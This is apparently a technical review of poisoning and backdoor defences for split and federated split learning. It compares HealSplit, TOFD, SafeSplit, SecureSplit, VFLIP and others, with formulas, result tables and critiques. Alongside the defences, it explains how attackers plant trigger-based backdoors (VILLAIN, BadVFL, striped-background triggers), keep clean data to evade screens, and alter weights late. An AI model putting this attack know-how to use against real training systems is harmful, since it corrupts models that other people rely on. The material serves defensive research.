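The published losses don't quite fit this description. The vanilla teacher's loss covers only whether a sample is poisoned, and the student's own loss covers only that and which client sent the sample. Neither includes the sample's class, which the student needs to check that artificial samples match their labels. Unless the formulas contain a misprint, the student could learn the classes only by imitating the AD teacher.

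### How well HealSplit worked

Xie and Lyu tested HealSplit on MNIST with ten clients, two of them hostile, and a ResNet-18 network. All clients took part in every round, and the servers merged models by plain averaging. The table compares HealSplit's test accuracy with the best result among ten other methods, including ShieldFL, which compares encrypted updates:

| Poison | Best other method | HealSplit |
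|---|---|---|
| None | 97.61% (trimmed mean) | 97.17% |
| Input data | 83.73% (ShieldFL) | 96.86% |
| Weights | 84.24% (ShieldFL) | 95.99% |
| Smashed data | 96.90% (plain averaging) | 96.75% |
| Labels | 82.95% (Krum) | 96.72% |
| Input data and smashed data | 76.34% (DnC) | 93.88% |
| Weights and smashed data | 78.82% (DnC) | 92.44% |
| Labels and smashed data | 75.33% (DnC) | 93.88% |

HealSplit stayed above 92% under all seven attacks, and its lead was largest under the combined ones. The attack on smashed data alone is a weak test of detection because it did no harm under plain averaging. Merging by median fell to 68.57% under the same attack, which suggests that a poorly matched merging rule can worsen results.

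Xie and Lyu then removed parts of HealSplit and tested it against combined poisoning of inputs and smashed data. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.88% to 90.99% without the vanilla teacher, to 87.34% without the AD teacher and to 74.38% without distillation, which is slightly worse than DnC, a much simpler method. On CIFAR-10, removing distillation lowered accuracy from 53.87% to 42.75%. They didn't test a version with a different detector or one that deleted suspicious samples without replacing them, so it isn't clear how much the graph or the artificial data contributes.

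The paper also gives a proof that replacing poisoned samples reduces the variation between the gradients in the server model. The theorem requires every client to have the same proportion of clean samples. Honest clients have only clean samples, so the condition can hold only if the hostile clients have no poisoned samples either. The proof therefore doesn't cover the attacks in the experiments.

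### Comparing clients class by class

TOFD starts by asking whether a client's data for a given class looks like everyone else's. For each client and class, the server compresses the smashed data to a few dimensions and records the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ in each. It compares these with a running reference for the class, which has means $\mu'_j$ and standard deviations $s'_j$. The measure is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which for distributions of this kind is

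$$W = \sqrt{\sum_j \left[(\mu_j - \mu'_j)^2 + (s_j - s'_j)^2\right]}$$

This screening can expose false labels. If a client labels 3s as 4s, the server files the smashed data from those 3s under 4, where it lies far from the reference.

After each round, the server updates the reference using only samples it has accepted. The new reference is 80% old reference and 20% accepted data, so after ten rounds only about 11% of the original remains. The reference has to move because the client model keeps changing during training, and with it the smashed data for the same picture. It still lags behind, which increases every client's distance. The server therefore judges each distance against the other clients' distances, using a robust version of the z-score. A client passes the first check for class $k$ if

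$$\frac{W - M_k}{\mathrm{MAD}_k / 0.6745} \le 3$$

where $M_k$ is the median distance for the class and $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, meaning the median of the clients' deviations from $M_k$. Dividing by 0.6745 makes this comparable to a standard deviation when the data follows a normal distribution.

Suppose six clients have distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 4.0. The median is 1.25. The deviations from it are 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 2.75, and their median is 0.15. The limit is therefore

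$$1.25 + 3 \times \frac{0.15}{0.6745} \approx 1.92$$

The last client, at 4.0, is far above the limit, so the server flags it. A limit of three ordinary standard deviations above the mean would miss this client, because its own value raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which puts the limit at about 5.1.

The check still needs an honest majority. If three of the six clients are at 4.0 and the others at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the median rises to 2.6 and the limit to 8.8, so the check flags nobody. It also accepts a client at 1.9, whose data then helps to form the next reference.

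An honest client with unusual data can also fail this check, for instance if its owner writes 7s with a crossbar. TOFD therefore tests flagged clients a second time. The server pools the class data of all the clients that passed and measures how far the pool would shift if it added the flagged client. It readmits the client if this shift is no larger than the largest shift that removing any one accepted client would cause. Xie and colleagues call this limit the margin perturbation.

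The result depends heavily on how much data the flagged client has. Suppose the smashed data is one-dimensional and the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The five accepted clients each send 100 samples, with means from 1.0 to 1.4 and standard deviation 1. Removing one of them shifts the pool by at most 0.05. A client with a mean of 4.0 and 100 samples would shift it by 0.64, so it stays out. With only five samples, the same client would shift the pool by 0.046, so the server would let it back in.

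This suits honest clients that have only a few examples of a class. But it could also help attackers who spread poisoned samples thinly across many devices, because TOFD accepts every sample of that class from a readmitted client without further checks.

### Filtering samples and learning from the rejects

When a client fails both checks for a class, TOFD concludes that it is attacking that class. It still accepts the client's data for other classes and examines its samples for the suspect class one by one. For each sample, it computes $D_k(z)$, the squared distance from the class reference, scaled by the reference's spread in each dimension. The server rejects the sample if the distance exceeds

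$$\tau_k = Q_{3,k} + (1 + m_k)\,\mathrm{IQR}_k$$

where $Q_{3,k}$ is the value below which three-quarters of the accepted clients' distances lie, and $\mathrm{IQR}_k$ is the range covered by the middle half of them. The number $m_k$ runs from 0 for the class with the smallest margin perturbation to 1 for the class with the largest. If the middle half of the distances lies between 2 and 4, the threshold is 6 for the most uniform class and 8 for the most varied one.

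The server also makes use of the samples it rejects. It trains a second network, with the same structure as the server model, on the rejected data so that it learns the patterns the attack creates. Xie and colleagues call it the adversarial guidance model, $R$. The server model $h$ then trains on the accepted data with an extra term in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} - \frac{\lambda}{|Z^-|}\sum_{z \in Z^-} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(R(z)\,\Vert\,h(z)\bigr)$$

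$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual classification error, $Z^-$ is the set of rejected samples, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' predictions differ. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the server model's predictions move away from $R$'s. Suppose there are two classes and $R$ gives the first a probability of 0.9. If the server model also gives it 0.9, the divergence is zero. If the server model gives it 0.1, the divergence is 1.76, which lowers the loss by 0.35 at the default $\lambda$ of 0.2.

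This should help when the rejected samples have false labels. Its benefit is less clear when a hostile client alters its inputs but labels them correctly, because training then rewards the server model for contradicting correct labels. The same happens when the screen rejects data from honest clients. The divergence has no upper limit, so this term could dominate training if $\lambda$ is large. Xie and colleagues got the best accuracy at $\lambda = 0.2$, with similar results at nearby values.

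### How well TOFD worked

The main experiment used MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, and a ResNet-18 network. Clients had either uniform or non-IID data, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1 for the latter. The table gives TOFD's test accuracy and the best result from any of the 12 other methods:

| Poison | TOFD, uniform | Best other, uniform | TOFD, non-IID | Best other, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
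| Input data | 92.92% | 91.96% | 90.08% | 88.15% |
| Weights | 93.95% | 92.93% | 91.33% | 90.28% |
| Smashed data | 95.35% | 93.59% | 92.09% | 86.99% |
| Labels | 92.69% | 90.95% | 89.95% | 87.78% |
| Input data and smashed data | 85.81% | 80.34% | 81.79% | 75.11% |
| Weights and smashed data | 93.35% | 92.56% | 88.02% | 86.89% |
| Labels and smashed data | 83.70% | 78.45% | 80.48% | 75.22% |

TOFD had the highest accuracy in every column, though often by only one or two points. Its consistency is more important, because the best alternative changed from attack to attack. ShieldFL reached 92.93% against poisoned weights but only 11.29% against poisoned inputs. HealSplit came second against combined poisoning of inputs and smashed data, with 80.34%, but it scored 93.88% in its own paper with a tenth as many clients.

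Some of TOFD's lead comes from its higher accuracy when there is no attack. With uniform data, poisoned inputs lowered TOFD's accuracy by 3.10 points and Krum's by 1.96. So an operator who already uses Krum and worries only about poisoned inputs would gain little by switching.

The damage grew with the fraction of malicious clients. With non-IID client data and poisoning of both inputs and smashed data, TOFD's accuracy fell from about 92.5% without an attack to 91.04% with 5% of clients malicious, 88.50% with 10% and 79.09% with 25%.

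Removing parts of TOFD under the same attack, with 20% of clients hostile, gave these results:

| Version | Uniform | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.81% | 81.79% |
| Discards flagged clients entirely | 77.20% | 71.53% |
| One average margin perturbation for all classes | 80.50% | 74.48% |
| One average sample threshold for all classes | 83.70% | 78.54% |
| No extra loss term | 84.39% | 79.98% |

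Filtering individual samples matters most, and the extra loss term adds less than two points. On a system with little spare computing power, the guidance model would be the first part to drop.

TOFD's 77.20% accuracy under attack, in the second row, is surprisingly low. When data is uniform, the 80 honest clients hold the same kind of data as all 100 together, so discarding exactly the 20 hostile clients should leave accuracy close to the 96% that TOFD reached without an attack. The screen may have flagged many honest clients or missed many hostile ones, or poison may have entered through the averaged client models. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. Xie and colleagues do plot the share of poisoned samples that TOFD catches, which is higher than HealSplit's at every level of data imbalance they tested. But that measure ignores false alarms, so a screen that rejected every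 sample would get a perfect score.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Xie and colleagues also prove that training with TOFD converges, under four assumptions:

1. A small change in smashed data causes only a proportionally small change in the gradient, with the ratio limited by a constant $L_z$.
2. Compressing honest smashed data and restoring it causes an error of at most $\sigma_{sp}$.
3. The spread of honest smashed data in each class $k$ stays below a fixed limit $\Lambda_k$ throughout training.
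4. The bias $\delta$ from wrongly discarding honest samples shrinks to zero over time.

Let $\alpha$ be the largest possible share of poisoned samples that escape detection and $S$ the number of dimensions after compression. The gradient's bias is then at most

$$\varepsilon = \max_k \sqrt{S}\,L_z\left(\sqrt{S}\,\Lambda_k + \delta + \frac{\sqrt{\tau_k\Lambda_k}}{1-\alpha}\right) + 4L_z\sigma_{sp}$$

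and after $T$ training steps, with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most

$$O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right) + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

The first term falls to a tenth if training runs a hundred times longer. The second doesn't shrink with training, so the theorem allows a permanent error. It would allow one even if all the poison were detected, because several terms in $\varepsilon$ don't depend on detection.

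The theorem takes the share of poison that TOFD misses as given, so it doesn't show that TOFD detects attackers. Its fourth assumption, that the harm from false alarms disappears, is the most doubtful for non-IID clients, since data from a person with unusual handwriting may look suspicious in every round.

The bound also seems to understate the effect of poison from accepted clients. It uses the sample threshold $\tau_k$ to limit how extreme undetected poison can be, but TOFD applies that threshold only to clients that fail both checks. A hostile client that passes either check can send a few samples that exceed the threshold. The bound also has no term for weights that a client corrupts after sending its smashed data.

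### Other methods from 2026

SecureSplit, the defence by Dou and colleagues for vertical split learning, screens embeddings for backdoors. It first compresses them to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together. It then expands them again with a polynomial transformation that exaggerates small differences. The server takes the median of the expanded embeddings, finds the radius $R$ that covers the nearest half, and enlarges it to

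$$R_{adp} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{a + \sigma}\right)R$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the embeddings and $a$ is a setting. It discards everything outside this radius. With $a = 0.5$, a variance of 0.5 doubles the radius, while a variance of 3.5 increases it by only a quarter. The idea is that poison raises the variance, so the screen becomes stricter during an attack.

Against the VILLAIN backdoor on CIFAR-10, SecureSplit reduced the attack success rate from 76% to 6% and kept accuracy at 85%. When principal component analysis, a simpler method, replaced UMAP in the compression step, the attack success rate in the same test was 25%.

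SecureSplit would need changes before it could protect federated split learning. It assumes that most embeddings are clean, and the default attack poisoned only 1% of them, but if 20% of the clients in a federated system were hostile, they could poison a fifth of all samples. SecureSplit also uses a single centre for all classes, so if the clients' data is uneven, it could flag an honest class far from that centre as an attack. TOFD's class-by-class comparison is designed to avoid this.

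*USPLIT-VQA* (2026) describes a U-shaped system for answering questions about images. Labels stay on the clients, so the server can't group smashed data by true class as TOFD does. The system reduces the weight of suspicious clients at the merging step instead of filtering samples. In one test, a hostile client flipped 30% of its labels and put a white square on 20% of its images as a backdoor trigger. The system cut that client's weight by 98.2%. Accuracy was 65.2% and the attack success rate was 0.6%, compared with 61.2% and 44.1% when all clients had equal weight. Performance declined as the share of hostile clients rose.

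BESplit also uses smashed data to weight clients, but to correct for uneven data. Xie, Lyu and Huang (2026), in *BESplit*, are the same three researchers who developed TOFD. They train the network to output an amount of evidence $e_i$ for each of $N$ classes. Its uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{N}{\sum_i (e_i + 1)}$$

With ten classes, the uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when there are 90 units of evidence for one class and none for the others. The server records how much of each client's evidence supports the labels the client sent. It also records two more detailed measures of uncertainty, one for ambiguous data and one for gaps in the model's knowledge. A client's model is meant to get more weight as the support for its labels rises and less as either uncertainty rises.

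BESplit also pairs clients whose data is complementary. If one has mostly cats and another mostly dogs, the server uses some of each client's smashed data to balance the other's training, and sends the resulting gradients only to the client that supplied the data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 non-IID clients, BESplit reached 59.82% accuracy, versus 50.21% for ordinary SplitFed. Its accuracy fell to 55.65% without pairing and to 57.49% without the special weighting. A third part of BESplit trains a small extra model so devices can make predictions without the server.

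BESplit has not been shown to defend against poisoning, because its experiments included no hostile clients. The weighting might reduce the influence of a client with false labels, since the evidence would contradict them. But a hostile client could send easy, correctly labelled examples to earn a high weight, then upload a corrupted client model. If its data uncertainty were half that of each of nine otherwise identical clients, that alone would raise its share of the merged model from 10% to 18%. The printed formula for uncertainty about the model gives negative values whenever there are more than two classes, so the ratio meant to penalise uncertain clients would favour them. The code may use a different version.

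Pairing clients creates another risk, because a hostile client's smashed data can enter an honest client's training. An operator who wants BESplit's benefits should therefore screen the data before pairing.

### Covering the gap left by poisoned weights

HealSplit and TOFD both did well against poisoned weights, which seems to contradict the limit of checking only smashed data. HealSplit raised accuracy from 44.74% under plain averaging to 95.99%, and in TOFD's own tests accuracy rose from 18.56% to 93.95%. Yet neither paper describes a step that removes a corrupted client model before the federation server merges it. TOFD's extra loss is meant to reduce the remaining damage, but it changes only the server model and learns only from rejected smashed data.

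One possible explanation is when the attacker alters the weights. Both papers say this happens before aggregation, but not whether it happens before or after the client sends its smashed data. A screen can catch the unusual smashed data that a client produces by running its batches through altered weights, but a client that alters the weights after its last batch produces no such data.

Anyone adopting either method should use a robust aggregation rule on the federation server and test the late version of the attack, in which the client sends clean smashed data throughout the round and alters its weights when it uploads them. If the operator has some trusted inputs, the federation server could run them through each uploaded client model and compare the outputs. This would expose large changes to the weights, no matter when the client made them. An attacker might still find changes that barely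 affect those outputs, so the inputs should stay secret and change between rounds.

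## Catching backdoors that leave accuracy intact

Most poisoning can be detected because it lowers the model's accuracy, but a backdoor changes the model's answers only when its trigger is present. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so testing on them rarely reveals the backdoor. In *SafeSplit*, Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) had two of ten clients train several networks to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. A VGG11 network reached 47.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the attack and 49.7% with it, yet it classified 76.7% of those cars as birds. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 66.6%, a drop that an operator would probably miss without a run free of the attack for comparison.

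### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Planting a backdoor is easiest when the clients have the labels, as they do in federated split learning. A hostile client adds a trigger to some of its images, labels them with the target class and trains as usual. The trigger is the one thing these images share, so the network learns to associate it with the target class. Rieger and colleagues used a coloured rectangle as one trigger and a striped background as another. The background trigger requires no image editing, so anyone can set off that backdoor by photographing a scene with a striped background. Honest clients have too few such pictures to correct it.

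Poisoning more data doesn't always make the backdoor stronger. Without a defence, the striped-background attack succeeded 85.3% of the time when hostile clients poisoned a quarter of their data and 88.7% when they poisoned half. The rate fell to 59.3% at three-quarters and 24.0% at 100%. Rieger and colleagues think that a client that trains almost entirely on one class overfits, and that honest clients then easily undo the change. An attacker therefore does better by keeping plenty of clean data, which also makes the attack harder to spot.

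Shabbir and colleagues describe a refinement in which the hostile client trains an auxiliary model to tell clean images from triggered ones by their smashed data. This makes the server model more sensitive to the trigger, though it might also make the poisoned samples easier to screen out.

In vertical split learning, where clients can't change the labels, the attacker instead finds examples that already belong to the target class and adds the trigger to those. The model then learns from the server's correct labels to associate the trigger with the target class. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to examples from other classes.

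VILLAIN, which Bai, Chen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, does this with embeddings. The hostile client needs one labelled example of the target class and uses the gradients it receives to infer which other examples belong to it. It then replaces each of their embeddings $E$ with

$$E' = E + \lambda m$$

where $m$ is a fixed pattern and $\lambda$ its strength. A larger $\lambda$ makes the backdoor more reliable but also easier to detect.

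Two attacks share the name BadVFL, and both put the trigger in the input features. According to *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024), the hostile client in the attack by Xuan and colleagues first replaces its target-class data with data from other classes, so that the trigger is the only clue to the label in that client's features. The attack by Naseri and colleagues decides where to put the trigger using a saliency map, which shows the features that most influence the model. It also moves the poisoned embeddings closer to those of the target class. A defence that stops one attack may not stop the other.

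*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that research has exaggerated the danger of all these attacks. Its example is a maker of wearable devices that supplies data to an insurer. The device maker has no right to know what the insurer is predicting, and may not know how many classes there are. The paper concludes that none of the existing attacks is feasible without such knowledge. It also found that attacks with near-perfect success in earlier papers achieved very little on realistic datasets.

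This criticism is convincing for vertical split learning but doesn't extend to federated split learning, where a client with its own labels knows the task and can label any image as the target class. A vertical client can add a trigger to an embedding whenever it likes because it contributes to every prediction, whereas a device in federated split learning sends smashed data only for its own inputs. Altering that data could make the server misclassify those inputs, but a backdoor that affects other people's devices needs a trigger in the image itself.

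### SafeSplit and the return to a safe checkpoint

Rieger and colleagues designed SafeSplit for sequential U-shaped training, in which the server holds only the middle layers. Ordinary aggregation rules don't work there because the server has nothing to merge. Each client also starts from a different model, so two clients with identical data would produce different updates.

Waiting until the end of the round to check for backdoors doesn't help. If client 3 planted a backdoor, clients 4 to 10 have trained on top of it, and the server would have to discard their work too. The server could repeat the round without client 3, but another hostile client that behaved well the first time could attack during the repeat.

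SafeSplit therefore checks the server model after each client's turn. With $N$ clients, the server keeps the last $N$ versions of its layers and gives each version two scores. The first compares the updates by frequency:

$$S_t = \mathrm{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t - B_{t-1})$$

Here $B_t$ is the server model after turn $t$, and DCT is the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. SafeSplit keeps only the low-frequency waves, which describe broad changes across the grid, and drops the high-frequency ones, which describe differences between neighbouring numbers. It measures the distance from $S_t$ to every other stored update and sums the $N/2+1$ smallest distances, much as Krum does.

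The reasoning is that a network's slow waves change most when it learns something new, while its fast waves change later, during fine-tuning. A backdoor contradicts what honest clients have already taught the network, so it should cause large changes in the slow waves. This explanation is less solid than the test results, because renumbering the neurons in a layer changes the frequencies without changing the network's predictions, so a "slow" change has no fixed meaning. The comparison can still work because every version of the server model uses the same numbering.

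The second score measures rotation. The server uses the row and column averages of each weight matrix to turn the weights into points on a plane, and finds each point's angle $\theta$ from the horizontal axis. The rotation between two turns, as a fraction of a full circle, is

$$R_D = \frac{\theta(t) - \theta(t-1)}{2\pi}$$

A point that moves from (3, 1) to (3, 2) rotates about the origin from 18.4 to 33.7 degrees, or 0.042 of a circle. If it moved to (6, 2) instead, it would not rotate. Rieger and colleagues say this makes the score robust to differences in learning rate, but the formula doesn't fully support that. Doubling the first step would take the point to (3, 3), a rotation of 26.6 degrees instead of 15.3. The server scores each version by how far its rotation differs from those of the majority of versions nearest to it.

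A version passes if it is among the $N/2+1$ lowest on both scores. The server starts with the newest version and works backwards until it finds one that passes. It restores that version and tells the next client whose first and last layers to start from. Suppose there are ten clients, so the six lowest pass each check:

| Check | Versions that pass |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 9 |
| Rotation | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10 |
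| Both | 1, 4, 6, 7 |

If client 10 has just finished, training continues from client 7's version. SafeSplit doesn't expel the clients whose work it skips, so an honest client gets another chance in the next round.

Each check keeps six of the ten versions, so at least two versions pass both and there is always one to return to. But each check also excludes four versions when every client is honest. If honest scores fell in random order, the newest version would fail at least 40% of the time. Rieger and colleagues say that honest clients are excluded occasionally, and they measured a modest loss of accuracy. After 50 rounds without an attack, accuracy was 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it.

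### How well SafeSplit worked

The standard experiment had ten clients, two of them hostile. On most datasets, each client drew 80% of its data from all classes and the rest from one main class. On CIFAR-100 and the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, the data was IID. These are the attack success rates, which Rieger and colleagues call backdoor accuracy, and the accuracies on clean images:

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SafeSplit | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, SafeSplit |
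|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| GTSRB, rectangle | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

SafeSplit also reduced the striped-background attack's success rate to 0% when Rieger and colleagues tested 5 to 20 clients with a fifth of them hostile, varied the hostile fraction, and made the clients' data more uneven. The method assumes that at most $N/2-1$ of $N$ clients are hostile, or four out of ten. It worked on four network architectures, but the loss of accuracy varied. VGG11's accuracy under attack fell from 49.7% without SafeSplit to 43.0% with it.

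Even a model without a backdoor can show an attack success rate above zero. Rieger and colleagues put a red rectangle on test images, and a clean model classified 10.5% of those from other classes as birds, the target class, because the rectangle covers part of the picture and the model makes some mistakes anyway. The clean model's rate is therefore the right baseline. In another test, hostile clients tried to swap the labels of two classes. Their success rate averaged 22.7% without a defence and 3.8% with SafeSplit, close to the 3.4% of a clean model.

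SafeSplit never examines the first and last layers, which stay with the clients. This seems reasonable in the set-up Rieger and colleagues tested, since a backdoor trained only into the last layers did not take hold even without a defence. In their tests, SafeSplit also stopped attackers who adjusted their training to lower the two scores. In ZORRO, by Sheybani and colleagues, the clients run the check themselves and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they ran it correctly without revealing their layers.

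Rieger and colleagues compared SafeSplit with three older defences adapted from federated learning. They ran Krum on the distances between successive updates, added SafeSplit's rollback to the frequency-based method FreqFed, and tried differential privacy, which clips updates and adds noise. When the data was less evenly distributed than in the standard experiment, only SafeSplit removed the backdoor.

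### Checking embeddings in vertical split learning

VFLIP, the defence by Cho and colleagues, looks for triggers when the finished model is in use. It can do this because, in attacks on vertical split learning, the trigger appears only with target-class examples during training but with examples from other classes in use. Suppose four clients each hold a quarter of a picture. If three send embeddings typical of a truck and the fourth sends one with the trigger for "bird", that combination did not occur in training.

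To detect such combinations, the server trains a masked autoencoder, a network that reconstructs missing parts of its input, on embeddings from the last pass through the training data. The network learns to reconstruct one client's embedding from all the others together, and also from any single other client's. For each new example, the server uses client $j$'s embedding to predict client $i$'s and measures the error:

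$$s_{j\to i} = \lVert \hat{h}_{j\to i} - h_i \rVert$$

Here $h_i$ is the embedding client $i$ sent and $\hat{h}_{j\to i}$ is the prediction. An error above client $i$'s threshold counts as a vote against it. If the votes exceed half the number of clients, the server discards the embedding and reconstructs all the embeddings from the remaining ones. Across five datasets, VFLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. Reconstruction is useful because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, a vertical model needs every client for each prediction, so expelling one usually means rebuilding the whole system.

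The vote can easily fail when several clients are hostile. With eight clients, the server needs five votes to discard an embedding. If three clients are hostile and their embeddings don't produce votes against one another, all five honest clients must produce a vote against each hostile embedding, or its trigger gets through.

SecureSplit, by Dou and colleagues, instead removes poisoned embeddings during training. It applies a polynomial expansion to the clients' combined embeddings for each example, which can make poisoned embeddings easier to separate from clean ones. For example, suppose two clean points lie at 0 and 0.2 on a line and a poisoned point lies at 1.2. The poisoned point is six times as far from 0 as the second clean point is. If each point $x$ becomes $(x, x^2, x^3)$, it is about 12.5 times as far away.

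The filter can still exclude many honest examples. With the default setting, it expands the circle that holds half the points to at most 1.67 times its original radius. If the points followed a two-dimensional normal distribution and the multiplier were 1.5, the expanded circle would hold 79% of them. Real embeddings cluster by class, so the true share could be quite different, and Dou and colleagues don't report it.

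In the main experiment, one of four clients was hostile and poisoned 1% of the embeddings, starting at round 80 of 120. A second experiment had three hostile clients out of eight. The table shows the results for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Accuracy, 1 of 4 hostile | Attack success, 1 of 4 hostile | Accuracy, 3 of 8 hostile | Attack success, 3 of 8 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 78% | 97% |
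| Trimmed mean | 83% | 57% | 82% | 86% |
| Multi-Krum | 77% | 48% | 72% | 82% |
| VFLIP | 76% | 17% | 74% | 23% |
| SecureSplit | 85% | 6% | 86% | 4% |

The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum work on embeddings in this test, so the results are little evidence of how well they merge client models. SecureSplit kept the attack's success rate below 10% as Dou and colleagues raised the share of poisoned embeddings from 0.5% to 10%. It also withstood an attacker who adjusted the trigger's strength to stay just inside the radius.

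Most of the protection comes from transforming the embeddings. When Dou and colleagues applied the enlarged radius to the original embeddings, VILLAIN succeeded 67% of the time. With the transformation but without the enlargement, it succeeded 4% of the time and accuracy was 82%. Adding the enlargement raised accuracy to 85% and the attack success rate to 6%, which is a reasonable trade. The choice of filter matters too, since VILLAIN succeeded 19% of the time when k-means clustering was used on the transformed embeddings.

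A later method, *ProtoGuard-SL* (Shui, Jin and colleagues, 2026), treats each class separately. It takes the median embedding of each class and describes every example by its cosine similarity to each median. With three classes, a typical bird might have similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. An example labelled as a bird with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 would stand out because it is unusually close to the second class. The server ranks the examples in each class by their distance from the class's typical similarities and discards the most distant.

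Shui and colleagues also tested their method against VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the embeddings poisoned. It reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 6% and raised accuracy from 80% to 83%. When they stopped treating the classes separately, the attack's success rate rose to 23%. But by default, the method keeps an example only if its rank-based score exceeds 0.5, which discards about half of every class even when there is no attack. That loss may be acceptable for a server with plenty of data, but it may not be for one that relies on a few small devices.

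In the same test, VFLIP left an attack success rate of 35%, about double the figure from Dou and colleagues and far above the average in VFLIP's own paper. The higher share of poisoned embeddings may explain some of the difference. The two less favourable results also come from papers promoting other defences, and Zhihao Dou co-wrote both, so neither is an independent assessment of VFLIP. Shui and colleagues don't compare their method with SecureSplit.

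### SecureSplit in SafeSplit's setting

Dou and colleagues ran the only direct comparison of SecureSplit and SafeSplit themselves. They adapted SecureSplit to sequential U-shaped training by filtering the smashed data before it reached the server's layers. As in SafeSplit's standard experiment, two of the ten clients were hostile. These are the attack success rates:

| Dataset | No defence | SafeSplit | SecureSplit |
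|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 32% | 4% |
| ImageNette | 72% | 15% | 6% |
| MNIST | 92% | 23% | 5% |
| CINIC-10 | 87% | 27% | 8% |

SecureSplit was clearly better in this comparison, but SafeSplit did much worse than in its own paper, where the attack success rate on MNIST was 0%. One possible reason is that an earlier version of the SafeSplit paper printed arccos instead of arctan in the rotation formula, so anyone who implemented that version would have measured the wrong angle. Dou and colleagues don't say whether they used the original code.

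SecureSplit's result is also hard to explain. SecureSplit assumes that most of the smashed data is clean, but the figures in the standard SafeSplit experiment match those for hostile clients that poison 75% of their data. If the clients did poison that much, the median would lie among the poisoned samples during a hostile client's turn. SecureSplit could avoid this by pooling data from several clients, or the hostile clients might have poisoned less, but Dou and colleagues don't describe either.

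The comparison also depends on the trigger. A filter might detect a rectangular trigger because it changes the smashed data. An ordinary photograph of a car in front of stripes produces ordinary smashed data, and in a U-shaped system its false label never leaves the device. SafeSplit has an advantage against this second kind of trigger because it examines how training changes the server model. Dou and colleagues say they used SafeSplit's attack but don't specify which trigger. Until someone else repeats the comparison with the original code and both triggers, it is weak grounds for choosing SecureSplit for sequential training.

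### What carries over to parallel clients and merged models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of SafeSplit, SecureSplit, VFLIP or ProtoGuard-SL in which clients train in parallel and a federation server merges their models. Wan and colleagues, and Xie and Lyu, attacked systems of this kind, but they measured lost accuracy, and a backdoor can leave accuracy intact. The closest result is the backdoor test of *USPLIT-VQA*, which merges client models, but that test had only one hostile client.

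*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* notes that a client with both inputs and labels can use traditional backdoor methods, and this should still hold when client models are merged. It is less clear how much merging weakens the backdoor. Averaging with nine honest client models dilutes what the hostile client's layers have learned. But the main server also trains directly on the triggered samples, and a shallow cut gives the server more layers that can learn the trigger. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

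The defences also differ in what they compare, which determines how easily they could move:

| Defence | Original set-up | What it compares | Use in federated split learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSplit | Sequential, U-shaped | Successive versions of the server model | Plausible but untested |
| SecureSplit | Vertical | Embeddings of different examples | Possible with pooled data, but untested |
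| ProtoGuard-SL | Vertical | Embeddings within each class | Possible if the server has labels, but untested |
| VFLIP | Vertical | Different clients' embeddings of the same example | Not possible in its present form |

VFLIP checks one client's embedding of an example against other clients' embeddings of the same example. It can't work in federated split learning because each example belongs to only one client.

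SafeSplit should be easier to adapt when the main server keeps a parallel copy of its model for each client. All copies start the round from the same weights, so the server can compare their updates directly and leave out suspicious ones before averaging, without rolling anything back. With a single server model, the server could save a checkpoint after each client and use SafeSplit's original procedure. In both cases, the main server would need to share its list of rejected clients with the federation server.

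SecureSplit would need smashed data from many clients at once. If 20% of clients are hostile and each poisons 75% of its data, only 15% of the combined samples are poisoned, well below half. SecureSplit would still use a single median for all classes, which is a problem for honest clients with unusual data. Comparing samples class by class, as ProtoGuard-SL does, would help.

Class-by-class comparison has its own weakness when clients supply the labels. Suppose ten clients each send 100 samples spread evenly over ten classes, and two hostile clients relabel some of theirs as the target class after adding a trigger. The target class then contains:

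| Share of hostile clients' data poisoned | Poisoned samples | Genuine samples | Poisoned share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 50% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 75% | 150 | 85 | 64% |

At 50% and above, the poisoned samples outnumber the genuine ones, and the class median may represent the backdoor. The server could prevent this by limiting how many samples of one class it accepts from each client. A limit of 20 would leave at most 40 samples from the two hostile clients against 80 from honest ones. But an honest client whose data is mostly one class would lose some of its samples. The limit also wouldn't stop an attack that poisons a small share of the data, and in SafeSplit's experiments poisoning a quarter was more effective than poisoning three-quarters.

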